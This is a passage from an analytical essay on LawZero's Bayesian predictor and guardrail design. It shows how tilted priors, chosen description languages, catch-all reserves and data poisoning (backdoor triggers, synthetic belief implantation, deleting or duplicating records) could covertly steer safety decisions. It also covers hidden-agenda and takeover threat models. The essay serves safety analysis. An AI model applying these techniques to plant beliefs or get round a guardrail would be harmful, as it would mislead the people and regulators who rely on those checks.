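Length depends on vocabulary, as the "grue" example shows. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) adds the predicate "bleen" for things that are blue until the chosen date and green afterwards. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", the hypothesis that emeralds are always green is the more complicated one because stating it requires the date. A developer who chooses the language can handicap accumulation in the same way.

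Finally, a hypothesis can have a substantial prior in the formal model and still be left out of the calculation. In LawZero's design, the Predictor is a trained network, and a component called the Explainer is meant to improve on its direct answers. The Explainer proposes a small set of statements that might bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true and averages over the possibilities. The choice of statements matters because the network is inexact. An exact Predictor would give 0.455 whether it averaged over whether the compound accumulates or over whether it breaks down quickly, because both divide up the same total probability. The Explainer also selects the unobserved statements on which the network trains. If it never proposes that the compound builds up in groundwater, the network may learn no connection between large releases and harm and answer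 0.01, although the formal prior gives accumulation half the weight.

Bengio and colleagues provide a partial safeguard by requiring the Explainer to include the truth of a claim among its statements whenever a query involves a source making that claim. If a query quoted a toxicologist's warning about groundwater, the calculation would therefore include accumulation, but the safeguard doesn't cover a danger that nobody has described. An omission by the Explainer makes the Predictor depart from the posterior Pₙ, which is an error by the design's standard, and better training should reduce it. But if the hypothesis is outside the class or has a negligible prior, training reinforces the low probability, as it does with any tilted prior.

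### Reserving weight for the unknown

People leave hypotheses out without meaning to. Pierre Duhem observed in 1906 that refuting the particle theory of light doesn't establish the wave theory, because light might be something else. In geometry, by contrast, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists regularly fail to think of such further possibilities. He found many cases in which they accepted the best theory available when the same evidence supported another that nobody had yet thought of and that later scientists adopted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. If Stanford is right, even a list that experts draw up in good faith will often be incomplete. A developer who omits accumulation in bad faith can therefore claim that it never occurred to anyone.

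One response is to include a catch-all hypothesis, which reserves some probability for the possibility that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Abner Shimony developed the idea in 1970 and advised against assigning a number to that probability. John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, meaning that their priors come from its share and the older theories' priors stay the same.

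Suppose a system that answers the release question with 0.019 reserves 5% for the unknown. If q is the chance of severe harm when neither listed account is true, the answer becomes

0.95 × 0.019 + 0.05 × q

Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the risk could be anything from 1.8% to 6.8%. The company holds back the release when the risk exceeds 5%, so the decision now depends on whether q is above about 0.64. A developer who wanted the release to go ahead could reserve 3% instead. The risk would then be at most 4.8%, and the release would pass for any value of q.

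If the guardrail always used the top of the range, as a cautious regulator might want, it would block things people do safely every day, because with 5% in reserve the top of the range is above 5% for any action with the slightest listed risk. To be useful, the catch-all needs a value of q, or a size of reserve, that suits the question, so the developer has another number to choose.

### What likelihood the catch-all should have

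The usual objection to catch-alls is that "something else" makes no definite predictions. If c is the reserve, x the probability that the catch-all gives to the data, and L the average probability that the listed hypotheses give to them, the updated reserve is

cx / (cx + (1 − c)L)

With c at 5%, the reserve stays at 5% if x equals L, rises to 34% if x is ten times larger than L, and falls to 0.5% if x is ten times smaller. Nobody can calculate x, because nobody knows what the unlisted hypotheses are. A developer could therefore choose x to steer the result, and the choice could be very hard to notice. If the catch-all gives each of 1,000 records a probability just 1% lower than the listed hypotheses do, the reserve shrinks to about two in a million, even though the published prior for the unknown is still 5%.

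Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the catch-all's likelihood is undefined and propose a method that doesn't need a value for it, called open-minded Bayesianism. One version includes symbols for the catch-all's prior and likelihood in every formula. The other omits the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. Both versions allow comparisons between listed hypotheses, because the unknown quantities cancel. They recommend the conditional version for ordinary work. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, they switch temporarily to the symbolic version to give it a prior retroactively and work out what the old data imply about it.

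They admit that the resulting beliefs are conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. That may be enough for a scientist who wants to know which of several theories is best supported. But a guardrail has to compare a risk with a threshold, and a probability of 0.019 that assumes one of the two listed accounts is true doesn't show whether the risk is above 5%.

Sterkenburg and de Heide doubt that the symbols mean much. A reserve of definite size, even if unknown, limits how much weight later hypotheses can take, but a reserve with no definite size sets no clear limit. Earman had worried that a definite reserve could run down, leaving late theories with hardly any initial weight. A definite reserve still seems preferable as a guardrail, since outsiders can see when it is running low.

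Sterkenburg and de Heide also prove that none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions guarantees convergence to the true hypothesis, even after somebody has added it to the list. An endless series of false hypotheses, each tailored to the data so far, can keep overtaking the true one if each gets full credit for fitting old data. A prior that favours short descriptions offers some defence, because a hypothesis that only encodes past data needs a description about as long as the data. Sterkenburg and de Heide instead give a new hypothesis no special credit for old data. They set its likelihood on those data equal to that of the system's own past forecasts, so it can gain further weight only through its later predictions. Combined with a limit on the priors of new hypotheses, this restores a convergence guarantee, but the food inspector would have to order more dishes before she could conclude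 that the test strips were at fault.

Their remedy makes no difference for the compound. Accumulation fits the old records exactly as well as dilution does, so adding accumulation late with weight w gives the same answer as including it from the start with that weight.

Most of these methods preserve the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities when a new hypothesis is added, which at least stops a developer from using the update as an excuse to change how the old ones compare. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) examines a rule of this kind for unforeseen possibilities. The rule is weakest for the most radical discoveries, those that add a whole new dimension to the description of the world. For these, the paper finds that the rule becomes trivial except in special cases.

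A more promising reply is to divide the catch-all into parts specific enough to have likelihoods. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does this for supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the standard model of particle physics, and for the related grand unified theories. For each piece of evidence that these theories could explain, the model includes the hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. This hypothesis can have a likelihood even if nobody knows what the other theory is, because it specifies what that theory explains.

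A developer could add a similar hypothesis for the compound, that some unlisted mechanism leaves small releases clean but makes a full-scale release harmful. If the hypothesis is defined to fit the clean records exactly as well as dilution does, the developer can no longer choose its likelihood, and further clean records can't count against it, but the developer can still choose its prior weight. Suppose the new hypothesis puts the chance of severe harm at 0.9 and takes its weight proportionally from the two listed accounts. A weight of 2% raises the answer from 0.019 to 0.037, and the company goes ahead with the release. A weight of 4% raises it to 0.054, and the company holds back.

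## Poisoning the text and data that shape a predictor's beliefs

The Scientist AI's prior is meant to be a formula that people can read, but an ordinary language model has no such formula. It learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing, and what it absorbed from that writing serves as its prior when somebody asks about the compound. It tends to give more weight to claims that people write often and confidently, even if a thousand articles all copied one press release. If nobody ever wrote that such compounds build up in groundwater, the model will rarely suggest that they do.

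Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured something close to this prior. They used multiple-choice questions to record how probable a language model found each of 24 false claims, then trained the model further on documents that treated the claim as true. On most of their measures, the starting probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how fully the model adopted the claim. As in Bayes' rule, similar evidence had more effect when the model had initially found the claim more probable.

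LawZero wants to avoid inheriting a prior of this kind, so the Predictor designed by Bengio and colleagues doesn't start from an existing language model. But the planned short-term guardrail does, and the Predictor will still learn mostly from records of what people wrote.

An outsider can try to influence this text by publishing pages and hoping that a developer collects them, but the pages have to pass the developer's filters and compete with everything else on the subject. A developer has far more control because it selects the sources, sets their proportions, filters out unwanted material and can commission synthetic text. Filtering alone can be effective. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) kept text on dangerous biology out of a model's training for safety reasons, and found that later training could not easily fill the resulting gap in knowledge. A filter that removed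 articles about groundwater accumulation might leave a similar gap without adding any false text.

### What an outsider can plant

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison because they are trained on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were meant to install a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, so that the model would produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise.

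One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on a smaller dataset, so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

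These experiments planted triggered behaviour without changing the models' beliefs about the world. A few documents may suffice because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, and clean text therefore doesn't train the model to respond to it differently. Clean text usually does contain evidence about a claim in chemistry, so the experiments don't show that 250 articles could make a model predict that a compound is harmless. A backdoor could still steer predictions covertly if its trigger were something like a product's name, because the model would answer other questions normally and its average log loss would barely change. However, when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened.

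Removing suspicious documents may not be enough. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes an account of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first. This behaviour also had a trigger, but the training examples described good conduct, so a filter for harmful text would have found little to remove.

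Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, came closer to changing beliefs. They replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models became more likely to repeat medical errors, without a trigger. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models. A tilted prior would likewise change a model's answers without changing its scores. The errors are evidence of a changed belief, although Alber and colleagues didn't test whether the models would defend them when challenged or apply them in unrelated tasks.

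Some publishers appear to be trying this outside the laboratory. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish huge numbers of pro-Kremlin claims but have very few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) reported a much lower figure from four chatbots. About 5% of their answers repeated Kremlin disinformation and 8% referred to the sites, results the paper attributed mainly to gaps in credible coverage. A chatbot with web search can repeat a page it never trained on, so neither audit establishes that the network changed a model's beliefs or planted a trigger. If gaps in coverage are the main cause, planted text is most likely to work on subjects that few other people have written about.

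### What a developer can implant

Slocum and colleagues give the clearest evidence that training text can change what a model treats as true. They wanted to control models' factual beliefs for safety purposes, so they used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which an AI writes thousands of documents set in a world where a claim holds, and researchers then fine-tune a model on them. For each of 24 claims, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 such documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

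Researchers tested whether a model had done more than memorise a false claim by checking whether it used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim under pressure, and whether its internal activity resembled its response to true statements. For the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F, the tasks included writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, neither of which asked about the claim directly. Models trained on the less outlandish claims generally applied them. Telling a model that its training had just included something false, and that it should answer from common sense, reduced its adherence only slightly. Four rounds of argument with a second AI usually failed to change its answer, and giving another model more time to reason had almost no effect.

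At least by those tests, these were changes in belief that needed no trigger. They were weaker for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

Belief in a claim typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed more. The 250 documents that sufficed for a backdoor aren't directly comparable, because Souly and colleagues scattered theirs through an entire training run, whereas Slocum and colleagues concentrated theirs in a short final stage that only a developer would normally control. It is still unclear how many documents an outsider would need to implant a belief during full-scale training.

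Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell false statements from true ones. The probes caught most of the false claims, but they missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier but recent events. The finding most relevant to covert steering is that the probes mistook false claims for true ones when no earlier text contradicted them. A claim that the compound breaks down at any scale would have the same advantage, because no measurement contradicts it. The result for the later events needs some caution, though, because the model already rated the false versions as likely before the claims were implanted.

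*Belief* may also be too strong a word. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is about as hard to establish whether a fine-tuned model believes something as it is for any other model, and that the model might be playing a role. This objection matters a good deal to anyone studying deception but less to the company deciding on the release, because a guardrail that plays the role of a system with a 1% estimate lets through the same actions as one that believes it.

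Warning that a claim is false may not stop a model from learning to believe it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to believe the claim. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had been an Olympic sprint champion. According to an Ars Technica report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when documents repeated the warning many times or said the text came from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Even when documents included specific corrections, such as the name of the sprinter who really won, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

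Some ways of marking a text as false may work better than others. In an informal follow-up, the forum user gabeorosan found that plainly stating that the text was false did little, but attributing it to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who denied the claim, significantly reduced belief. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Negation Neglect* concluded that implanting beliefs with synthetic documents works for surprising reasons and so may become less reliable in future models. So far, however, Slocum and colleagues have found that implantation is more effective in larger models.

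### Deleting and duplicating observations

A system that performs explicit Bayesian inference doesn't absorb claims in this way, but an attacker can still choose which observations it sees. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who invents nothing and only removes or copies genuine records. Each record xᵢ gets a weight wᵢ, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if the attacker leaves it alone, and 2 or more if the attacker duplicates it. The posterior then becomes

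P_w(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(x₁ | H)^w₁ × P(x₂ | H)^w₂ × … × P(xₙ | H)^wₙ

The prior P(H) is the same as before. The weights change only the likelihood, by making some observations count several times and others not at all.

In the trial of forty animals, each sick animal multiplied the odds on "toxic" by 6, so deleting the records of five of the twelve sick animals divides the odds by 6⁵, or 7,776. The likelihood ratio drops from about 421,000 to about 54. System A, which started at even odds, still concludes that the compound is probably toxic. System B, which started at 99 to 1 for "harmless", falls from near certainty that the compound is toxic to about 35%, because the remaining evidence is too weak to outweigh its prior.

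Carreau and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Mexico that tested how microcredit affects the profits of 16,560 businesses. The original estimated effect was −4.71, with a 95% interval that included zero. After the attack deleted or duplicated 20 observations, 0.12% of the total, the estimate rose to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker reading the second result would probably expand the programme.

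That attack required a target posterior over every unknown in the model, but most attackers only want a particular decision. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can target the decision directly. A Bayesian decision-maker compares the expected losses of the options under the posterior, so the attacker only needs to change the sign of the difference between two expected losses. An observation's influence on that difference is, to a first approximation, the posterior covariance between the difference in the two options' losses and the observation's log-likelihood.

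They illustrated this with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from 919 homes in Minnesota. A hypothetical regulator must decide whether to require work to reduce radon in a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and the model's estimate of the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator requires the work. The attacker may delete data only from homes in other counties. Deleting seven of these homes, 0.76% of the data, lowers the expected health cost to about 1,976, so the regulator no longer requires the work.

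Homes in other counties affect the Lake County prediction because the model estimates all the counties together, using shared assumptions about how radon varies with uranium in the soil. The deletions lower the predicted level in Lake County and narrow the predicted spread. A narrower spread reduces the average cost because health costs grow steeply with high readings. Naveiro and colleagues picked Lake County because the decision there was close, and they gave the attacker full knowledge of the data, the model and the regulator's costs. The attack would presumably require more deletions if the decision were less close or the attacker had to guess the model. But guardrails also compare a single number with a threshold, and some of their decisions will be close.

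This kind of attack doesn't work on the release question, because each record of a small release multiplies the odds between dilution and accumulation by 1, so adding more records leaves the odds unchanged. The exception is when the prior links accumulation to something the records do measure, such as how quickly the compound breaks down in shallow soil, which an attacker could exploit. Without such a link, an attacker can tilt the prior instead, since tampering with observations works only on questions that the data address.

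In both cases the system can fit its data almost perfectly. After the radon attack, an analyst who checked the model against the remaining 912 homes would be using data the attacker had selected. Only a comparison with the original survey would reveal that seven homes were missing.

### Where contextualization helps

LawZero's main defence against planted text is contextualization, which records a claim as something a source said. Fornasiere and colleagues consider someone flooding the internet with pages stating that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat this claim, and each extra page would make the problem worse. In a contextualized dataset, each page would be further evidence about the people making it.

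Bayes' rule shows when this works. A record that a source asserted X changes the odds on X by

P(source asserts X | X is true) / P(source asserts X | X is false)

A society that exists to promote a flat Earth would say the Earth is flat whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and even a million copies of the claim would barely change the Predictor's beliefs. Even if the Predictor overestimated the society's reliability, satellite measurements and much other evidence would outweigh the claim. Contextualization should also make backdoors of the kind that Souly and colleagues planted less effective, because a page of gibberish would enter the data as a record of what the page contained, not as an example for the Predictor to imitate.

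The compound is harder, because the measurements can't correct a misjudged source. Suppose thirty websites state that the compound is safe at any scale, and the Predictor considers each site 1.2 times as likely to say so if the statement is true as if it is false. If it treats the sites as independent, their statements favour dilution by 1.2³⁰, about 237 to 1. Starting from even weights, the answer to the release question drops from 0.455 to 0.014, below the company's 5% limit. If the Predictor recognises that one company wrote all thirty, the factor is only 1.2 and the answer is 0.41. An outsider who hides the common authorship can therefore get the release approved, even though all thirty records in the dataset are accurate. Whether the Predictor suspects coordination depends on the evidence about the sites and on how much prior weight it gives to hidden campaigns.

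The trained network also has to use the source labels to judge reliability, as it should in theory. Results from ordinary fine-tuning give little reason to expect this. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, the models believed the claims about equally. In *Negation Neglect*, models accepted claims from documents labelled as unreliable.

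Neither result tests LawZero's design. Those models learned to predict text, whereas the Predictor has to estimate the truth of X separately from the fact that somebody asserted it. Bengio and colleagues say experiments must validate the premise that this distinction will carry over to subjects with few direct observations. The fine-tuning results are a more immediate warning for developers who build a guardrail from an existing language model and might hope that adding "this source said" to the text is enough.

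Bengio and colleagues claim only partial protection from poisoning. They concede that contextualization doesn't rule out "attacks that systematically affect the training distribution or the contextualizer itself", and they exclude deliberate selection of data from their analysis. They do say that selecting data to produce a particular effect would be difficult, especially with contextualization. The radon experiment is some evidence against this, although its model had far less data and the attacker knew everything about the model. All 912 remaining measurements were genuine, so contextualization would have correctly labelled every one as a fact, and the attack would still have worked.

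In principle, a Bayesian system could infer from the pattern of surviving records that someone had removed others. The 2026 design includes variables that represent which statements the dataset contains, but it treats them as causally exogenous, meaning nothing else in the model causes them. A Predictor built on that assumption seems unlikely to conclude that someone removed records because of what they showed.

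An attack on the contextualizer would be more direct, because the contextualizer labels records as measurements or claims. If somebody altered it to label one company's safety reports as measurements, the Predictor would treat their contents as established, without accounting for the company's motives. Bengio and colleagues suggest data-quality checks for suspicious observations, which could catch reports that conflict with other measurements. But these checks could miss a false report that the compound stays out of groundwater after a full-scale release, because no other measurement would conflict with it.

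## What safety arguments for a Bayesian predictor assume about its prior

LawZero's central safety result concerns the danger that a Predictor might acquire goals of its own during training, not the danger that people might corrupt it with poisoned data or a tilted prior. LawZero announced the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The full safety case also needs a neutral prior. If somebody has tampered with the prior, the mathematics still holds, but it no longer gives a reason to trust the answers.

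### Why training should seldom produce a dangerous Predictor

A network could in principle predict well almost everywhere and give falsely reassuring answers only where they would serve a hidden goal. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training favors such a network. Training rewards a Predictor only for coming close to the posterior Pₙ, not for what happens after people act on its answers. Those consequences can enter the data only as ordinary records for a future training run.

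Without such a reward, a dangerous Predictor could arise only by accident. The paper considers harms that require many safety judgements to be wrong in the same direction. In one example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 healthy users requires it to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of them. If each of those 10,000 errors occurs in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, the share of Predictors that make all of them is 10^−20,000. The figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

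Training also makes Predictors more accurate, and dangerous ones might be more common among the accurate ones. To allow for this, the paper sorts Predictors into loss bands. A band contains every Predictor whose training loss falls within a narrow range, and the loss here measures distance from Pₙ. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of a band. The theorem is

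P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

At any point in training, the Predictor is in some band. The dangerous fraction of that band was at most R_shell at the start, and training has multiplied it by at most C_bad, so the risk is at most R_shell × C_bad. Since this bound holds in every band, it also holds for the average over bands. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion in each band is dangerous at the start, and training can multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

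Nobody can yet calculate C_bad or R_shell for a real system. The argument for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about danger, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence, such as through a chance link between danger and the gradients that guide training. If testers found many dangerous Predictors in one band, that would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but Bengio and colleagues concede that failing to find any wouldn't establish it.

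### The posterior judges its own danger

In the theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, subject to the guardrail, raises the log odds of a harmful event H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than A_safe compared with withholding every answer. The designers choose both H and A_safe. The probability p of H, with or without the answers, comes from Pₙ, the posterior that serves as the training target, so that posterior also determines what counts as dangerous.

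Suppose severe harm has a 1% chance even if the company never releases its compound. The dilution account predicts the same 1% after a release, while the harsher accumulation account still predicts 90%. The company releases the compound only if the answer it receives is below 5%. Let the guardrail and A_safe both allow an increase of up to 1 in log odds.

With even weights on the two accounts, a Predictor that talked the company into the release would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 45.5%, an increase of 4.4 in log odds, and would count as dangerous. With weights of 1:99, the posterior chance of harm after a release is only 1.9%, an increase of 0.65, so the same reassuring answer is safe by definition. If the compound does accumulate, the true increase is 6.8, but the theorem does not use that number. Bengio and colleagues state that they measure safety relative to Pₙ, not the truth.

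The tilt even lowers the bound. In this example, the worst any Predictor can do is bring about the release, which scores 0.65 under the tilted posterior. This is below the limit of 1, so R_shell is zero, and so is the theorem's bound on the risk of training a dangerous Predictor.

A tilted prior can affect many answers in a coordinated way, so the problem isn't limited to cases like the release, which depends on a single answer. It extends to the harms the theorem is about, which take many coordinated errors. If no data yet bear on the hypothesis that long, friendly conversations gradually make healthy users vulnerable, and a developer gives it a very low weight, Pₙ can underrate the harm on all 10,000 turns of the chatbot example. A Predictor that matches Pₙ on those turns has made no errors, so the figure of 10^−20,000 doesn't apply to it. The low weight shifts all the answers together,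 so the coordination doesn't have to arise from thousands of separate accidents, which would be improbable.

The safety case also requires the whole system to stay within A_safe even when the Predictor matches Pₙ perfectly, and the paper notes that somebody must check or assume this for each deployment. This requirement does not close the gap, because the check also uses Pₙ, and the tilted posterior passes with its 0.65.

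None of this contradicts what Bengio and colleagues claim. They treat it as a separate concern that somebody might engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior steers deployment towards harm. A neutral process for constructing the target is one of the four ingredients of their full safety case, and they leave open whether Pₙ identifies the relevant hazards at all. In its announcement, LawZero says that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems, but it doesn't list an engineered prior, so readers of the announcement alone would miss that concern.

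### Consequence-invariance holds for any prior

The paper formalizes having no stake in the outcome as consequence-invariance, which it defines by shuffling possible futures. An allowed shuffle relabels future events, leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability. For example, if somebody will toss a fair coin tomorrow, an allowed shuffle can swap heads and tails. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every allowed shuffle, so it can't favor heads over tails.

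In a longer example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction influences the direction. A biased forecaster could steer the number to +5 by predicting "up" whenever it is below 5 and "down" whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because any pull towards +5 on one side of zero requires an equal pull towards −5 on the other. The paper acknowledges that it could still hold the number near zero, the only target that stays the same when positive and negative are swapped.

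Bengio and colleagues prove that Pₙ is itself consequence-invariant. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(x and y and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ)

A shuffle doesn't change the dataset Dₙ, because the data are already in the past. It also preserves prior probabilities, so the numerator and denominator of the fraction stay the same and the answer doesn't change. The proof doesn't depend on which prior P₀ is, so it holds for a prior tilted 99 to 1 as well as for an even one.

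The paper acknowledges that the definition gives "neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior". A lopsided prior makes fewer futures equally probable, so it permits fewer shuffles and the Predictor has fewer tests to pass. In a footnote, the paper considers a prior concentrated on a single possibility, which passes easily. It concludes that any definition of invariance that Pₙ satisfies must depend on the prior.

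The test doesn't apply to the compound, even if the prior gives the accumulation and dilution accounts equal weight. The paper groups causal models with the past, so no allowed shuffle turns one account into the other. Consequence-invariance rules out a preference among futures that the system's beliefs treat alike, but it doesn't constrain the beliefs themselves.

A related rule forbids the training process from selecting Predictors by the consequences of their answers. A developer could train with one prior, look at the answer to the release question, change the prior and train again without any single run breaking this rule, because the selection happens between runs and is among priors rather than Predictors. Only the separate assumption of neutral construction rules out this procedure.

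### Ten extra bits

The main support for that assumption is the preference for short theories. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes the ideal result of training as "the predictor that fits the data and has a small description length". The 2026 paper treats a prior of this kind as broad and neutral, and suggests that mechanisms able to sustain a difficult harmful plan should take up only a small part of it.

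The argument goes back to the 2025 paper, where Bengio and colleagues answer a worry they trace to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A theory might explain the data well but also contain hidden instructions for pursuing a goal, and it could then influence the system's answers. They reply that every ten bits of instructions would lower the theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and that an elaborate agenda would need many more bits than that. They also argue that the instructions would tend to make the theory's predictions less accurate, partly because planning a takeover uses computation that the network needs for accuracy. They add that this threat needs more research.

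This argument is reasonable for hidden agents, but covert steering doesn't need one. A description language that makes the accumulation account ten bits longer than the dilution account penalizes an ordinary chemical hypothesis by the same factor of 1,024, which lowers the answer to the release question from 0.455 to 0.011. The second penalty doesn't prevent this, because both accounts predict the existing records equally well. A tilt of 99 to 1 takes only 6.6 bits, less than the eight that computers normally use to store a single letter.

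In reply to the worry about hidden agents, the later paper also argues that if a theory involving a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could find it by asking the system for its explanations. The theory would predict the agent's harms too, which would make the guardrail more cautious. Neither point applies well to a prior tilted against accumulation. An explanation based on dilution contains nothing sinister for people to find, and the tilt makes the guardrail less cautious.

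Defenders of the design can answer that a simple, fixed and public language would leave little room for tampering. A general-purpose language made of mathematics, code and ordinary words has no special terms for one company's compound, and readers would notice if somebody added them. A standard theorem also supports this answer. If a k-bit program translates between two languages, then the lengths of any theory's shortest descriptions in those languages differ by at most k bits.

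The theorem is less reassuring than it seems, because a translator between two practical programming languages probably takes thousands of bits, and ten are enough to decide the release. Measuring length in ordinary words can also bias the prior. A common method gives frequent words short codes and rare words long ones, so a word that people use 1,000 times less often takes about ten more bits. If chemists write "dilution" far more often than the name of the mechanism by which this compound might build up, accumulation gets a longer description, and therefore a lower prior, even if nobody has tampered with the language. Someone who wants that bias only has to leave the method unchanged.

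The reply works better against large-scale steering. Suppose a developer can choose among a great many respectable languages, each equally likely to favor either account in a given pair of rivals. The developer would have to try about two languages to get the desired result on one pair, but about a million to get it on twenty unrelated pairs at once. So requiring a simple public language probably does prevent a developer from dictating answers on many separate subjects, and it would make a custom vocabulary conspicuous. It gives less assurance about a single question that the developer already had in mind when choosing the language.

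The 2025 paper also proposes giving the system every theory that human scientists have put forward, so that none is overlooked. This would help if toxicologists have already published the accumulation account. But the system would still evaluate that account by its prior and likelihood, and the prior would still include the ten-bit handicap.

### Acting on the most alarming plausible theory

A guardrail can use the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory instead of averaging over theories. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the others may outnumber that member. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the correct member's. Real theories aren't equally credible, so the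 method drops the implausible ones before taking the highest probability.

The exact rule ranks theories by posterior weight. It keeps each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The paper proves that if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never drops the true theory, however much data arrives. As long as the true theory stays in, the reported figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof doesn't require independent observations, nor does it require rival theories to make different predictions.

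The rule requires a value of α that suits the prior weight of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. A simplified version of the rule, which keeps every theory with at least 5% of the leading theory's weight, shows the difficulty.

| Prior weights | Averaged answer | Highest answer among theories kept |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation 50%, dilution 50% | 0.455 | 0.90 |
| Accumulation 1%, dilution 99% | 0.019 | 0.01 |
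| 1,000 versions of accumulation sharing 50%, dilution 50% | 0.455 | 0.01 |

At 50:50 the rule keeps the alarming theory and the guardrail blocks the release. At 1:99 the alarming theory has about 1% of the leading theory's weight, so the rule drops it. Although the rule was designed for caution, its answer is then 0.01, which is less cautious than the average of 0.019, because the average still counts the alarming theory in proportion to its weight.

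The exact rule gives the same results when α is 5%. If accumulation is true, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90% when accumulation's prior is 50%, but there is no guarantee when its prior is 1%. Restoring the 90% figure for the 1% prior would require an α below 0.1%, and the rule would then keep accumulation at odds of 1:99. A developer who knew this could use the ten-bit language, which gives accumulation a prior of just under 0.098%.

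The result in the last row of the table requires no tilt in the total weight. Suppose the accumulation account comes in 1,000 versions that differ only in the release level at which build-up begins. Stating the level to one part in 1,000 takes about ten bits, so each version has roughly a thousandth of dilution's weight. Averaging adds the versions together, so no weight is lost, but the cautious rule is applied to each version separately and excludes them all. A developer could therefore defeat the rule just by describing the danger in fine detail and the reassuring account in broad terms. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to derive bounds from partial explanations, such as "it accumulates at some level", and a solution might close this gap.

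Their paper includes a simpler rule for independent observations, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. When the two theories have equal weight, the rule uses accumulation, whose product is 0.45 against 0.005 for dilution. When the weights are 1:99 in favor of dilution, it narrowly uses dilution, with 0.0099 against 0.009. The rule's guarantee holds only if all the theories predict different observations, so it wouldn't apply to the compound in any case.

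The paper's experiments used a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards. An unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with α near zero prevented most explosions, but they rejected almost every action, so the agent earned very little reward. With α near 1, they rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the cautious rule did about as well as plain averaging. The simulation drew the true reward pattern from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the experiments don't test how well any of these guardrails work with a bad prior.

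### Confidence intervals and agents

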